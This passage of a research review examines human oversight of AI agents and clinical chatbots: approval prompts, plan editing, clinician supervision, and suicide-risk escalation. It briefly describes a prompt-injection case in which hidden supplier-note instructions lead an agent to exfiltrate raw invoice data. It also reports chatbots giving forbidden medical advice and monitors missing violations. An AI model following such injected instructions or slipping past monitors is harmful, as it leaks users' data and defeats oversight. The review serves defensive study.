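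Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, with no reliable difference between groups. A company judging these permission systems by user surveys would therefore have had no reason to prefer the ones that blocked more.

### Showing what an action would lead to

Even an attentive person can't judge an action from its description if the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the breach.

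Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of approval prompt with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
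| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The statement of the combined effect may have helped further. In the example, the statement was that the file contained raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. After statistical adjustment, people who saw the statement approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than people who saw only the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The statement made no visible difference when the breach depended on a chain of steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with either prompt.

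In this study, people's confidence also matched their accuracy better as the prompts improved, whereas the new *Magentic-UI* display made people more confident in their mistakes. This may be because the prompt described the action's effect and left people to compare it with their instructions, while the *Magentic-UI* display had already marked the requirements as met or not. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this explanation would need to be tested separately.

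The drawbacks of the fullest prompt grow when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose that only ten of every 1,000 requests are unsafe and people respond as they did in the experiment. Replacing the short description with the fullest prompt would prevent about three unsafe approvals, but people would also refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and spend nearly five more hours deciding. Such prompts are better reserved for actions that could do serious harm.

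The prompt also depends on software working out the consequences correctly. Participants always saw accurate statements, but in a separate test the monitoring software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer would have received no useful warning about the rest.

### Taking part in the plan and its execution

People can also step in earlier, by changing the agent's plan or correcting its actions as it works. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as making a credit card payment and booking a flight. The agent first wrote a plan and then turned each main step into an action. It ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than those of 2026.

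He and colleagues divided people into four groups. One group only watched, as a baseline for the agent working alone. The other three could edit the plan, intervene in the execution, or do both. Those who could intervene were able to approve each action, comment on it or replace it with their own. The table gives the percentage of tasks that ended with a correct result.

| Task | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
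|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |
| Currency exchange | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Weekday alarm | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Trip to Japan | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |

The differences across all six tasks weren't statistically significant, but three of the tasks show how involvement helped or harmed.

The currency task required two transactions. The plan put both into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always failed unless someone split the step, which few people did. In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and editing made it worse. Success fell from 95% to 75% when people could change only the plan. The same breakage reduced the quality of the other two plans that had started out correct, but it didn't significantly lower success on those tasks.

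The plan for the trip to Japan was also correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could intervene during execution sometimes corrected the choice, which raised success from 6% to 23%, but most let the wrong itinerary through. This was the only task in which involvement in execution significantly improved the result.

An error in execution may be easier to see because the person can compare the agent's actual choice with the request. To check a plan, they have to predict what the agent will do at each step. He and colleagues suggest showing the likely action beside each step and letting people change the plan during execution. In the currency task, someone who noticed the missing transaction halfway through could not add a step.

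Taking part didn't make people better at judging when to trust the agent. The currency plan couldn't have worked as written, yet 80% to 89% of people who couldn't edit it trusted it. Across the six tasks, people who could edit the plans were less confident but no better at telling good plans from bad ones. Involvement in both stages also increased their workload. Lower confidence is therefore no more reliable than high confidence as a sign that someone is checking well.

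### Planted errors and low stakes

Errors were much more common in these experiments than they would be with a good agent in practice. Half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe, and the agent in *Looks Fine to Me* delivered faulty code in four of every six tasks. Participants therefore had reason to stay alert. People who are used to an agent succeeding may miss more errors than these participants did.

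Low stakes could have the opposite effect. Yan's participants weren't spending their own money, and He and colleagues paid a bonus of only £0.05 for each good plan or correct result. One programmer in *Looks Fine to Me* said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more in serious work. People with their own data or reputation at risk might catch more errors. Interviews and usage records are better evidence of how much checking people do in practice, although they seldom show how many errors people missed.

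The detection rates also depend on which errors the researchers chose. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed between 8% and 75% of silent defects depending on the task, so a different set of six tasks could have produced a very different average. Comparisons within an experiment depend less on this choice if every group faces the same errors. Yan's groups did, and the sample was one of the larger ones, so that comparison is stronger evidence than the ranking of summaries by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, where each summary came with its own tasks and only 12 people took part.

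## Trials of therapy chatbots supervised by clinicians

A therapy chatbot can send a bad reply to someone who is already unwell, so some researchers have clinicians or other staff supervise the conversations. Trials rarely show how much this supervision contributes to patients' improvement.

### Forms of supervision

Staff can approve each message before the patient sees it, follow the conversation live, read the transcript afterwards, or review only the conversations that software flags. A therapist can also lead the sessions, with the chatbot in a supporting role.

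Only approval in advance keeps a bad message from reaching the patient. A live observer can interrupt the conversation, while someone who reads the transcript later can only correct the advice. That delay can range from minutes to days. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) mentions a health chatbot called Mo and says a physician had to rate each of its replies within 15 minutes. In *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging*, staff read the conversations two or three times a week, so a harmful suggestion could have gone uncorrected for days. Reviewing only the conversations that software flags takes less time, but staff won't see the problems it misses.

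*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies of mental health chatbots that write their own replies instead of choosing them from a script. It describes some form of human oversight for seven of the chatbots.

| Chatbot | Users | The human's part |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders | Staff supervised every reply |
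| VCounselor | People with mild distress | Counsellors followed the replies in real time |
| Clare R | Adults with anxiety, depression or loneliness | Moderators reviewed flagged content |
| Emohaa | Adults with depression and anxiety | Moderators monitored conversations and reviewed flagged content |
| Limbic Care | Patients in group therapy in Britain's health service | Clinicians ran the therapy and monitored the conversations |
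| ExpandXR | Police, firefighters and other first responders with post-traumatic stress | A therapist ran each session and could change or stop it |
| ComPeer | University students under stress | Researchers stayed in contact with participants |

Most of the other 14 studies reported no human monitoring while people used the chatbot. A few of those only described a design or used simulated users, so they had no patients to monitor.

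Reading the transcripts after a trial can reveal errors, but too late to protect the participants. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, a trial of the chatbot Woebot, researchers reviewed all the generated text after the trial and found no failures of the safeguards they had defined in advance. However, Olisaeloka and colleagues note that the same trial recorded four instances of undesired behaviour, none of them seriously harmful.

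Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that staff could read every message once a chatbot has many users. They suggest that software should pick out the riskier conversations for a person to review. Clare R's filter is designed to flag too much, so it misses fewer problems but gives the moderators more false alarms to read.

### The Therabot trial

The best-known trial of a supervised therapy chatbot tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College had been developing since 2019. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Major depression affected 142 participants, generalised anxiety affected 116, and 89 were at high risk of an eating disorder. Many belonged to more than one of these groups.

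The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks, the app prompted the Therabot group daily to talk to the chatbot. They could then use it for another four weeks without prompts. The table shows the average change in depression, measured with a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27.

| | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After four weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 | 3.50 |
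| After eight weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 | 3.71 |

A fall of five points or more counts as a meaningful improvement for an individual. The Therabot group's average fall exceeded five points, but people on the waiting list also improved, 43% as much as the Therabot group after four weeks and 53% as much after eight. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that users' depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51%, which includes improvement that some users would have made without a chatbot.

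Therabot users also did better on the other two conditions. After four weeks, the groups differed by 0.84 standard deviations for anxiety and 0.82 for concerns about weight. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.8 large. After eight weeks, the differences were 0.79 and 0.63. The estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for anxiety at four weeks ran from 0.38 to 1.30.

In *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a Mental Elf commentary on the trial, an academic points out that participants knew which group they were in and that about 27% were already receiving other treatment. People who answer an advertisement for such a study may also be unusually open to AI. Because the control group only waited, the trial can't show whether Therabot works better than another activity that takes the same time and attention. Heinz and colleagues call for that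 comparison.

### How often staff stepped in

Staff saw Therabot's replies only after it had sent them, and contacted the participant to correct any that were inappropriate. Olisaeloka and colleagues call this the most rigorous human-in-the-loop approach in their review, but a participant could have read an inappropriate reply and acted on it before staff corrected it.

Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. Only the 13 corrections are a count of Therabot's errors, because a safety concern could arise from what a participant wrote even if Therabot responded well.

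About 101 participants used Therabot and sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 26,000 in total. If Therabot replied once to each message, staff corrected only about one reply in 2,000. The true error rate could be higher, because this counts only the errors that staff noticed, and it is hard to stay alert for errors this rare. To estimate how many the staff missed, a second team could read a random sample of the same transcripts without knowing which replies staff had corrected.

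Safety claims are hard to compare between trials. Olisaeloka and colleagues count Therabot's inappropriate medical advice as an adverse event, but a later paper on another chatbot cites the Therabot trial as having had no adverse events. None of the 21 studies in Olisaeloka and colleagues' review explicitly defined the term.

Therabot combined two language models, Falcon-7B and LLaMA-2-70B, which are far weaker than 2026 models. A newer chatbot might make fewer or different errors, so Therabot's correction rate is a poor guide to how much supervision a newer one would need.

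### A chatbot between group sessions

Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, used a chatbot to support treatment led by people, whereas the chatbot in the Therabot trial provided the treatment itself. Students at a Romanian university attended four weekly group sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Between sessions, they could talk to a chatbot that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had instructions based on the same therapy.

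Nineteen students started the trial and 17 finished. All had mild or moderate symptoms, and the researchers excluded anyone who had a current psychiatric disorder or suicidal thoughts, or who took psychiatric medication. Average anxiety fell by 3.0 points on a scale from 0 to 21, and well-being improved. Depression and social anxiety did not change significantly.

Supervision relied mainly on alerts. Students could share a conversation with a therapist or flag it as inappropriate, and software was set to flag any mention of self-harm or abuse. A flag would have sent the conversation to a therapist for urgent review, but there were no flags during the study.

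This is weak evidence that the chatbot was safe. The published averages imply that the 17 students sent it only 686 messages in total. If it had needed correcting as often as Therabot, we would expect about 0.3 corrections, so the most likely number was zero. Even if 16% of students like these would trigger an alert over a month, a group of 17 would produce none about 5% of the time.

The absence of alerts is also little evidence against errors that neither the student nor the software would recognise. Advice can be wrong for a particular person without sounding inappropriate or mentioning self-harm. Tulbure and colleagues describe continuous human oversight, but when describing the software they say that therapists could review conversations that students had shared or flagged. The students held 74 conversations with the chatbot and shared 31, of which 26 came from one person. Therapists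 may therefore never have read the other 43.

The study had no control group, and Tulbure and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the group sessions. Some students credited the sessions. One liked the chatbot but said the sessions had helped much more, because talking honestly to other people was calming. Half of the students sent the chatbot 15 messages or fewer, so it's also unlikely to have caused all of the improvement.

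### Separating the chatbot from the supervisor

Random assignment makes the Therabot trial much stronger than the student pilot, but it doesn't separate the chatbot's effect from the supervisors', because the trial tested only two of the four possible combinations of having or not having the chatbot and supervision.

| | No supervising staff | Supervising staff |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | Depression fell by 2.63 points | Not tested |
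| Chatbot | Not tested | Depression fell by 6.13 points |

The difference of 3.5 points is the combined effect of the chatbot and its supervisors. To find what supervision adds, researchers would have to compare the two cells in the bottom row.

The interventions probably explain little of the average improvement. If about half of the 142 participants with depression were in the Therabot group, and the 28 interventions reached 28 different people in that group, each intervention would have had to lower the person's score by about nine points to produce the whole difference between the groups. A phone call or message from staff is unlikely to do that.

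Supervision could help even people whom the staff never contacted. Patients may trust a chatbot more, or tell it more, if they know that a professional is watching. Tulbure and colleagues think this knowledge probably helped maintain their students' trust. But several students valued the chatbot because they felt it couldn't judge them, so knowing that a professional is watching could also have the opposite effect.

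Supervision may also do much more to prevent rare harms than to reduce average symptoms. If one of the 15 safety interventions prevented a suicide attempt, it would have justified the staff's work but hardly changed the group's average depression score.

A trial could separate these effects by randomly assigning patients to four groups:

1. A waiting list.
2. Regular check-ins with staff, but no chatbot.
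3. The chatbot, with staff responding only to emergencies.
4. The chatbot, with the same emergency response and staff who also read and correct its ordinary replies.

All four groups would need access to emergency help, because leaving someone in danger would be unethical. Comparing the third and fourth groups would show the effect of routine review, while the second would show how much people benefit from contact with staff alone. Both chatbot groups should get the same explanation of who might read their messages, so that differences in trust don't distort the comparison. After the trial, clinicians who don't know which group a transcript came from could count the errors in each group's transcripts.

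Such a trial would have to be large. If depression scores vary as much as they did in the Therabot trial, about 48 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.5 points. The same chance of detecting a one-point benefit from routine review would require about 580 per group. If supervision reduced serious harm, detecting a drop from 2% to 1% of patients with the same probability would require about 2,300 per group.

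Tulbure and colleagues propose a simpler trial in which everyone attends group therapy and only some also get the chatbot. This would show what the supervised chatbot adds to the sessions, but not whether the supervision makes it work better or more safely. Dartmouth reports that by July 2026 several trials of Therabot in clinical settings were finishing or about to start. Jacobson, who leads the work, has been urging lawmakers and regulators to ensure that clinicians oversee such systems, so varying the oversight in one of those trials would be especially useful.

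Comparing patients who got more clinician time with those who got less can't replace random assignment for measuring the effect of clinicians' help. Palmer and colleagues (2026) tested a digital programme from the company ieso that combined AI with support from clinicians, and report results comparable to those of care delivered by people. Clinicians spent an average of 1.6 hours in sessions with each participant, with a range of 31 to 200 minutes. If people with worse symptoms got more time, comparing participants by clinician time could make the clinicians' help look useless or even harmful.

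### What physicians' edits changed

The most detailed measurements of clinicians correcting a medical chatbot come from research on diagnosis, not therapy. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version of AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients about their symptoms. This version was not allowed to give individual medical advice. After the interview, it wrote a medical note and a draft message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A physician could edit both before approving the message or asking for a follow-up consultation.

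Actors played patients in 60 invented cases. For comparison, early-career physicians interviewed the same actors under the same rules. So did a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who often work under a physician's supervision. The overseeing physicians, who had a median of 12 years' experience, didn't know who had conducted each interview. Other physicians judged the diagnoses from before and after the edits. Software checked whether the first diagnosis on each list was correct.

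| Who interviewed the patient | First diagnosis correct | Message approved, with or without edits | Cases in which edits improved the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 81.7% | 93.3% | 4 of 60 |
| Early-career physicians | 53.3% | 80.0% | 12 of 60 |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 63.3% | 93.3% | 10 of 60 |

The overseers' edits made AMIE's diagnoses worse in 13 cases and better in only four. The model of intervention predicts this pattern for a stronger system. The same overseers improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses three times as often. With only 17 changed cases, the result for AMIE could be partly luck.

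The edits may also have had benefits that diagnosis ratings don't measure. Physicians often added advice to seek more urgent care, which could protect a patient even if the diagnosis stayed the same. They shortened AMIE's notes, for example by cutting its reasons for a diagnosis, and this loss of detail may explain some of the lower ratings. But the independent physicians judged the overseer's final decision favourably in only half of AMIE's cases, and they usually complained that the overseer hadn't edited the notes appropriately.

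A check at the end also can't prevent errors during the interview. Raters found that AMIE had given individual medical advice in 10% of the interviews, even though a second AI component screened every reply. Patients saw this advice before any physician did. AMIE covered only 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners considered important, although the human groups covered fewer. If an overseer notices that a question was missed, they can request a follow-up, but they can't find the answer in the transcript.

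Overseeing AMIE took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, though the saving is approximate because the two times come from different studies. Vedadi and colleagues also caution that the unfamiliar procedure probably made the clinicians look less capable than they are. The study had no condition in which AMIE's advice went to patients without approval, but it separated the overseer's contribution from the system's by rating each diagnosis before and after the edits. Researchers could do the same with a therapy chatbot if clinicians edited its drafts before it sent them.

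### A physician watching every conversation

Brodeur and colleagues later tested a newer version of AMIE with 100 real patients at a clinic in Boston. Each patient talked to it before an urgent care appointment, while a physician watched on a video call. The physician had to stop the conversation if there was an immediate risk of harm, if the AI seriously distressed the patient, if its advice could be dangerous, or if the patient asked to stop.

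The physicians never had to stop a conversation, but they made remarks to three patients. They asked one about symptoms to rule out an emergency, explained to another when to seek emergency care, and corrected AMIE's claim to the third that a past operation was still to come. A count of stopped conversations would not include these interventions.

With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. Clinic staff had also already ruled out emergencies, and the researchers excluded mental health complaints. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often a therapist would have to interrupt a therapy chatbot.

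The supervising physician may also have influenced how patients rated AMIE. After each conversation, the physician discussed it with the patient and corrected any errors. Patients filled in the questionnaire about the conversation and their attitudes to AI only after this discussion. Their attitudes had become more positive, but the study can't show how much of that change came from AMIE and how much from a reassuring talk with the physician.

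### Clinicians' ratings as a guide to revision

Clinicians can also influence a chatbot without intervening in a patient's conversation, by rating its replies during testing so that developers can change it before more patients use it. For the student pilot, three graduate students in clinical psychology pretended to be clients and judged whether the chatbot's replies were appropriate, clear and consistent with the therapy. The developers made all the changes the three testers suggested. No patients took part in this test, and the students who later used the chatbot still complained that advice such as "Breathe!" was repetitive.

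Developers can also use clinicians' ratings to compare two versions of a system. The developers of Limbic Care added software that interprets the patient's messages and emotions and guides a general language model's replies. Olisaeloka and colleagues report that clinicians rated the system higher with this software, both overall and for its relationship with the user. This comparison is more useful to developers than a single high score because it shows whether clinicians thought a particular change improved the system.

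A detailed rubric can show which part of a chatbot's intervention needs work. In *AI-guided digital intervention with physiological monitoring reduces intrusive memories after experimental trauma* (2025), an AI guide led participants through an exercise in five conversations. Two people graded more than 400 of these conversations with a rubric written for training human therapists. The average grade was 4.01, which the researchers describe as competent. The fourth conversation averaged 3.72 and the fifth 4.27, so the fourth would be the natural place to start revising.

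In the Boston study, three physicians rated each of AMIE's conversations, and patients answered many of the same questions. Both groups gave mostly favourable ratings, but the physicians' ratings tended to be higher. Physicians may be better at judging whether the AI asked the right medical questions, while patients know whether they felt understood. Developers who revise a chatbot only to please clinicians could therefore miss problems that make patients stop using it.

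Developers could also use corrections made during a trial to revise a chatbot. Trial staff contacted participants after Therabot had given medical advice, and a developer could use the chats containing that advice to train or test a filter that blocks it. To find out whether the revision helps, researchers could randomly assign new patients to the old or revised version, supervise both groups the same way, and compare the patients' symptoms and the number of corrections.

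## Passing users at risk from a chatbot to a clinician

Escalation means handing a conversation or case from an AI system to a person. Staff supervised every conversation in the Therabot trial, but a larger service may rely on software to alert a clinician, who then responds. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) tested this arrangement with Sona, a chatbot that talks with people about their well-being by voice or text.

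### One alert from start to finish

An alert can start with a questionnaire or a conversation. The questionnaire is the PHQ-9, a standard measure of depression. Its ninth item asks how often in the past two weeks the person has had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Any answer except "not at all" triggers an alert. In the second phase of the study, a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, also read the transcripts and raised an alert if it found evidence of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or imminent harm to others. The procedure then runs as follows:

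1. The software posts a message in the clinical team's chat channel. After a positive questionnaire, the app also tells the user to expect contact and shows the details of a crisis line.
2. The first available counsellor marks the message, so that colleagues know someone has taken the case, and phones the user.
3. The counsellor asks four set questions about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. If the user answers yes to any of them, the counsellor asks whether they are having thoughts of killing themselves right now. A yes to that question makes the result "acute positive", and a no makes it "nonacute positive".
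4. After either positive result, the counsellor carries out a short safety assessment and, where needed, writes a safety plan with the user and suggests services.
5. If the result is acute, the counsellor tries to keep the user on the phone while a colleague calls the user's emergency contact. The counsellor can also arrange transport to an emergency department or ask local services to visit.
6. If the user doesn't answer the first call, the counsellor emails crisis resources and phones up to three more times over the next three days.

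The classifier read each conversation only after it ended, so its alerts couldn't bring in a counsellor while the user was still talking. During the conversation, only Sona could respond. Its instructions were to respond to direct disclosures and to ask about safety when several indirect warning signs appeared together. The study measures response times from detection, so a user who mentioned suicidal thoughts early in a long conversation waited longer than the reported time.

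In a company post, *Building safety into mental health AI*, Glasner says Sona screens for risk in real time. That matches the instructions for the chatbot's own replies, but not how the study's classifier alerted counsellors. A monitor can work during the conversation. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tested one that checks each turn. Across 662 conversations, it caught 92% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 15% of the safe ones. The median gap between its first flag and the expert annotators' was zero turns.

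### The two phases

| | Phase one, April 2026 | Phase two, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Adults with a job or health insurance | The same, with at least mild depression or anxiety |
| Staffed hours | 8 am to 7:30 pm, Monday to Friday | 24 hours a day, five days a week |
| Source of alerts | Questionnaire | Questionnaire and conversations |
| Ways to make contact | Phone and email | Phone, text message and email |
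| People screened | 624 | 650 |
| Positive on the first questionnaire | 81 (13.0%) | 133 (20.5%) |
| Alerts | 81 | 284 |
| People with at least one alert | 81 (13.0%) | 172 (26.5%) |
| Average time to first outreach attempt | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| People reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |
| People who completed the risk questions | 22 (27%) | 53 (31%) |

The last two rows give percentages of the people with an alert.

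Counsellors reached a larger share of people in phase two, but this doesn't show that text messages worked better. The eligibility rules and staffed hours had also changed, and a person could trigger several alerts over 30 days, which gave counsellors more chances to reach them. The study also counted a reply to a text or email as contact in phase two, although in phase one it had counted two people who acknowledged an email as not reached.

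In phase two, 98 alerts led to contact: 58 by phone, 28 by text, five by email and seven by an unrecorded method. The share of alerted people who completed the risk questions rose by only four percentage points. Researchers could test what text messages add by randomly assigning alerts to phone calls alone or to both calls and texts.

### The risk levels and the one emergency

In phase one, 15 of the 22 people assessed answered no to all four risk questions, seven were nonacute positive, and none were acute positive. In phase two, counsellors completed 71 assessments with 53 people. Thirty assessments were negative, 40 were nonacute positive, and one was acute positive. Fifteen people made a safety plan.

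All 22 people in phase one had reported some thoughts of death or self-harm on the questionnaire, yet about two-thirds screened negative by phone. The questionnaire item is broad and includes passive thoughts about being better off dead. Some people may also have been less open with a stranger on the phone.

The person with the acute result had triggered an alert on the first questionnaire, but counsellors couldn't reach them by phone, email or text. The person triggered another alert on the 30-day questionnaire. This time they didn't answer the phone but replied by text, disclosing current suicidal thoughts and a concrete suicide plan. They declined a safety plan, and the counsellor couldn't reach their emergency contact. The counsellor asked the county's crisis service to intervene, and police visited. The person denied any intent to die and didn't go to hospital.

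This case shows why a low rate of acute risk among people who answered the risk questions offers limited reassurance about those who didn't. Across both phases, 178 of the 253 people with alerts never completed the questions. If acute risk were as common among them as among the 75 who did, about two would have screened positive for it, and the study's confidence interval allows for as many as 13. The true number could be higher if people in crisis are less likely to answer.

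### Staffing and participants' views

Participants could complete the questionnaire only during staffed hours but could talk to Sona at any time. As a result, eight of the 50 conversation alerts came at the weekend, compared with three of the 234 questionnaire alerts in phase two. Glasner and colleagues considered staffing adequate in both phases but don't report how many counsellors were on duty or how many hours they spent on alerts.

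The phase-two response time is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers could calculate it for only 91 of the 284 alerts. The longest delay among those was 58 minutes. If the other 193 include weekend alerts that waited until Monday, the true average was longer than reported.

The researchers interviewed seven people who had triggered alerts in phase two. Several found the contact reassuring, and one said it made them respect the app more. But the call surprised even some who remembered the app's warning. "I didn't think you guys would actually do it," one said. Another was uncomfortable giving emergency contacts' numbers to "a person who called me out of the blue". Participants suggested a clear notice at sign-up and an estimate of when to expect contact.

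These interviews are weak evidence that users in general accept the procedure. They covered people whom a clinician had contacted and left out anyone who found the calls intrusive and so avoided them.

### Fast outreach and actual contact

Time to outreach measures how quickly staff try to help, so a counsellor who phones within five minutes scores well even if nobody answers. Across both phases, 155 of the 253 people with alerts were never reached. Glasner's company post gives the 11-minute average from phase one but not the share of people reached.

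Other services have made contact more often than Sona, where 35% of phase-two alerts led to contact. In a suicide-prevention trial described in *Suicide risk and REDCap*, staff made up to three attempts and reached the person in 89 of the 125 cases that needed outreach (71%). In *Cerina*, a trial of an anxiety app, a university's well-being team phoned 26 students who had reported suicidal thoughts, and 19 responded. Sona's participants came from online research panels and hadn't necessarily been looking for help, so they probably had less reason to expect and trust a call than people in the other studies.

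Of the 155 people whom counsellors couldn't reach, 103 had at least one more conversation with the chatbot, Sona, after their alerts, and together they had 990. Continued use of the app doesn't show that someone is safe, but the chatbot could have asked these people when they would like a call or offered the risk questions on screen. Glasner and colleagues suggest testing prompts of this kind.

The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the procedure reduced suicidal thoughts, even when contact succeeded. Among people who reported such thoughts on the first questionnaire and completed another after 30 days, 22 of 47 in phase one and 45 of 83 in phase two no longer reported them. But some would have improved anyway, many were already getting treatment elsewhere, and about 40% of those who first reported suicidal thoughts didn't complete the second questionnaire.

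There is still a good argument for trying to make contact. Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, notes in *Chatbot Safety* (2026) that there is little evidence that showing people a crisis line helps. He calls for chatbots to connect users directly with crisis services or with staff who can book appointments. Glasner and colleagues argue that even incomplete contact may improve on what consumer apps offer. That is a low standard, since commercial AI apps averaged 24.9 out of 65 for crisis support in *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*, and none earned a "good" rating.

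Glasner is chief scientific officer of Pelago, the company that developed Sona. Pelago has a commercial interest in the results, so an independent group should repeat the study.

### Cases the software misses

In an external test on conversations that clinical experts had labelled, Sona's classifier flagged all 58 that showed active suicidal thoughts and only two of the 309 that showed no sign of a crisis. But these figures exclude ambiguous conversations, so the classifier would probably make more mistakes in ordinary use.

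During the study, clinicians looked for missed cases only among people who had reported suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire or triggered a conversation alert, and found none. They didn't check the conversations of the other 478 of the 650 people in phase two, and Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how many disclosures the classifier missed. Some participants may also have hidden suicidal thoughts because the app had warned them that a clinician might call.

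An audit of another mental health chatbot, Ash, shows how a developer can look for missed cases. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) sampled 20,000 real conversations. Four of the researchers work for Ash's developer. A language model screened each conversation four times and flagged 800 as possibly involving suicide or self-harm. Ash's live classifier had already flagged 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed. Even if all 456 were genuine, the classifier missed 15% of the cases.

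Ash had given crisis resources in 77 of the 80 cases the classifier missed, so the two safeguards together did much better than the classifier alone. But with an arrangement like Sona's, a missed alert means no phone call, even if the chatbot replies well.

The audit could also miss cases that the language model didn't flag. To check, clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations without knowing how the software had classified them. They found six involving suicide or self-harm. The language model had flagged all six, and Ash had provided crisis resources in each. With so few cases, the language model's true detection rate could be as low as 54%.

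A monitor can also check the chatbot's replies. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) tested ASTRA, a monitor that looks for risky behaviour by both the user and the chatbot. Clinicians wrote the 100 test conversations, with a mix of obvious and subtle signs of risk. ASTRA found every case in which a user expressed thoughts of self-harm, with no false alarms, but only 74% of the cases in which the chatbot responded badly to such thoughts.

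That difference matters because a user who gets a harmful reply may need a person's help most urgently. ASTRA's results also come from invented conversations in which risk was common, and Szoke and colleagues caution that these results don't show ASTRA is ready for real use.

### Reviewing an alert before calling

*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that gave 125 people a chatbot from the company Spring Health for two weeks. Software monitored the conversations in real time, and a clinician reviewed each flagged transcript before deciding whether to phone the user.

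Ten people (8%) triggered an alert, one each. Clinicians reviewed all ten alerts within two hours and decided that none needed a call. Five alerts concerned possible self-harm, but the users had mentioned things such as a relative's death or feeling like a burden, not suicidal thoughts. The other five concerned possible harm to or from other people.

The pilot is weak evidence about how often chatbot users need a call, because the researchers, several of whom work for Spring Health, excluded people who had recent suicidal thoughts or serious mental illness or were in therapy. And with only ten alerts, the true share of alerts needing a call could be as high as about 26%. The pilot does show that a sensitive monitor creates work even among people at low risk. It produced 80 conversation alerts per 1,000 people in two weeks, compared with 77 per 1,000 in about a month for Sona's more symptomatic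 phase-two group.

### Clinician load per 1,000 users

The Sona figures can be scaled to a service with 1,000 users:

| Per 1,000 users | Phase one, first questionnaire only | Phase two, about 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| People with an alert | 130 | 265 |
| Alerts | 130 | 437 |
| Alerts from conversations | Not monitored | 77 |
| Alerts that led to contact | 40 | 151 |
| Completed risk assessments | 35 | 109 |

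The phase-two figures are probably too high for a service open to everyone, because that phase admitted only people with symptoms. The phase-one figures cover a broader group but leave out conversation alerts and later questionnaires. Neither set of figures reliably predicts what would happen among people who seek out a chatbot because they need help.

Suppose an unanswered attempt takes five minutes, including record-keeping, and a successful contact takes 45. Suppose also that counsellors either reach the user on the first attempt or fail on all four. The alerts would then require about 60 hours of work per 1,000 users per month in phase one and about 210 hours in phase two. Counsellors would spend nearly half of the phase two hours on unanswered attempts.

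A fast response also requires a counsellor on duty, and covering 24 hours a day, five days a week, takes about 510 hours of staff time a month. With 1,000 users like those in phase two, the counsellor on duty would spend most of the time waiting for alerts. With 10,000 such users, alerts would keep about four counsellors busy on every shift, and the service would need more than four to respond within minutes.

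Raising the threshold for an alert can reduce the work. Stamatis and colleagues raised theirs after the first 10,000 conversations in their audit produced more false alarms than clinicians could keep reviewing. At first, a conversation went to a clinician if the language model flagged it in at least one of four readings. For the next 10,000, they required at least three, and the number to review fell from 276 to 68. All the known failures to provide crisis resources in the first batch would still have met the new threshold, but there were only three.

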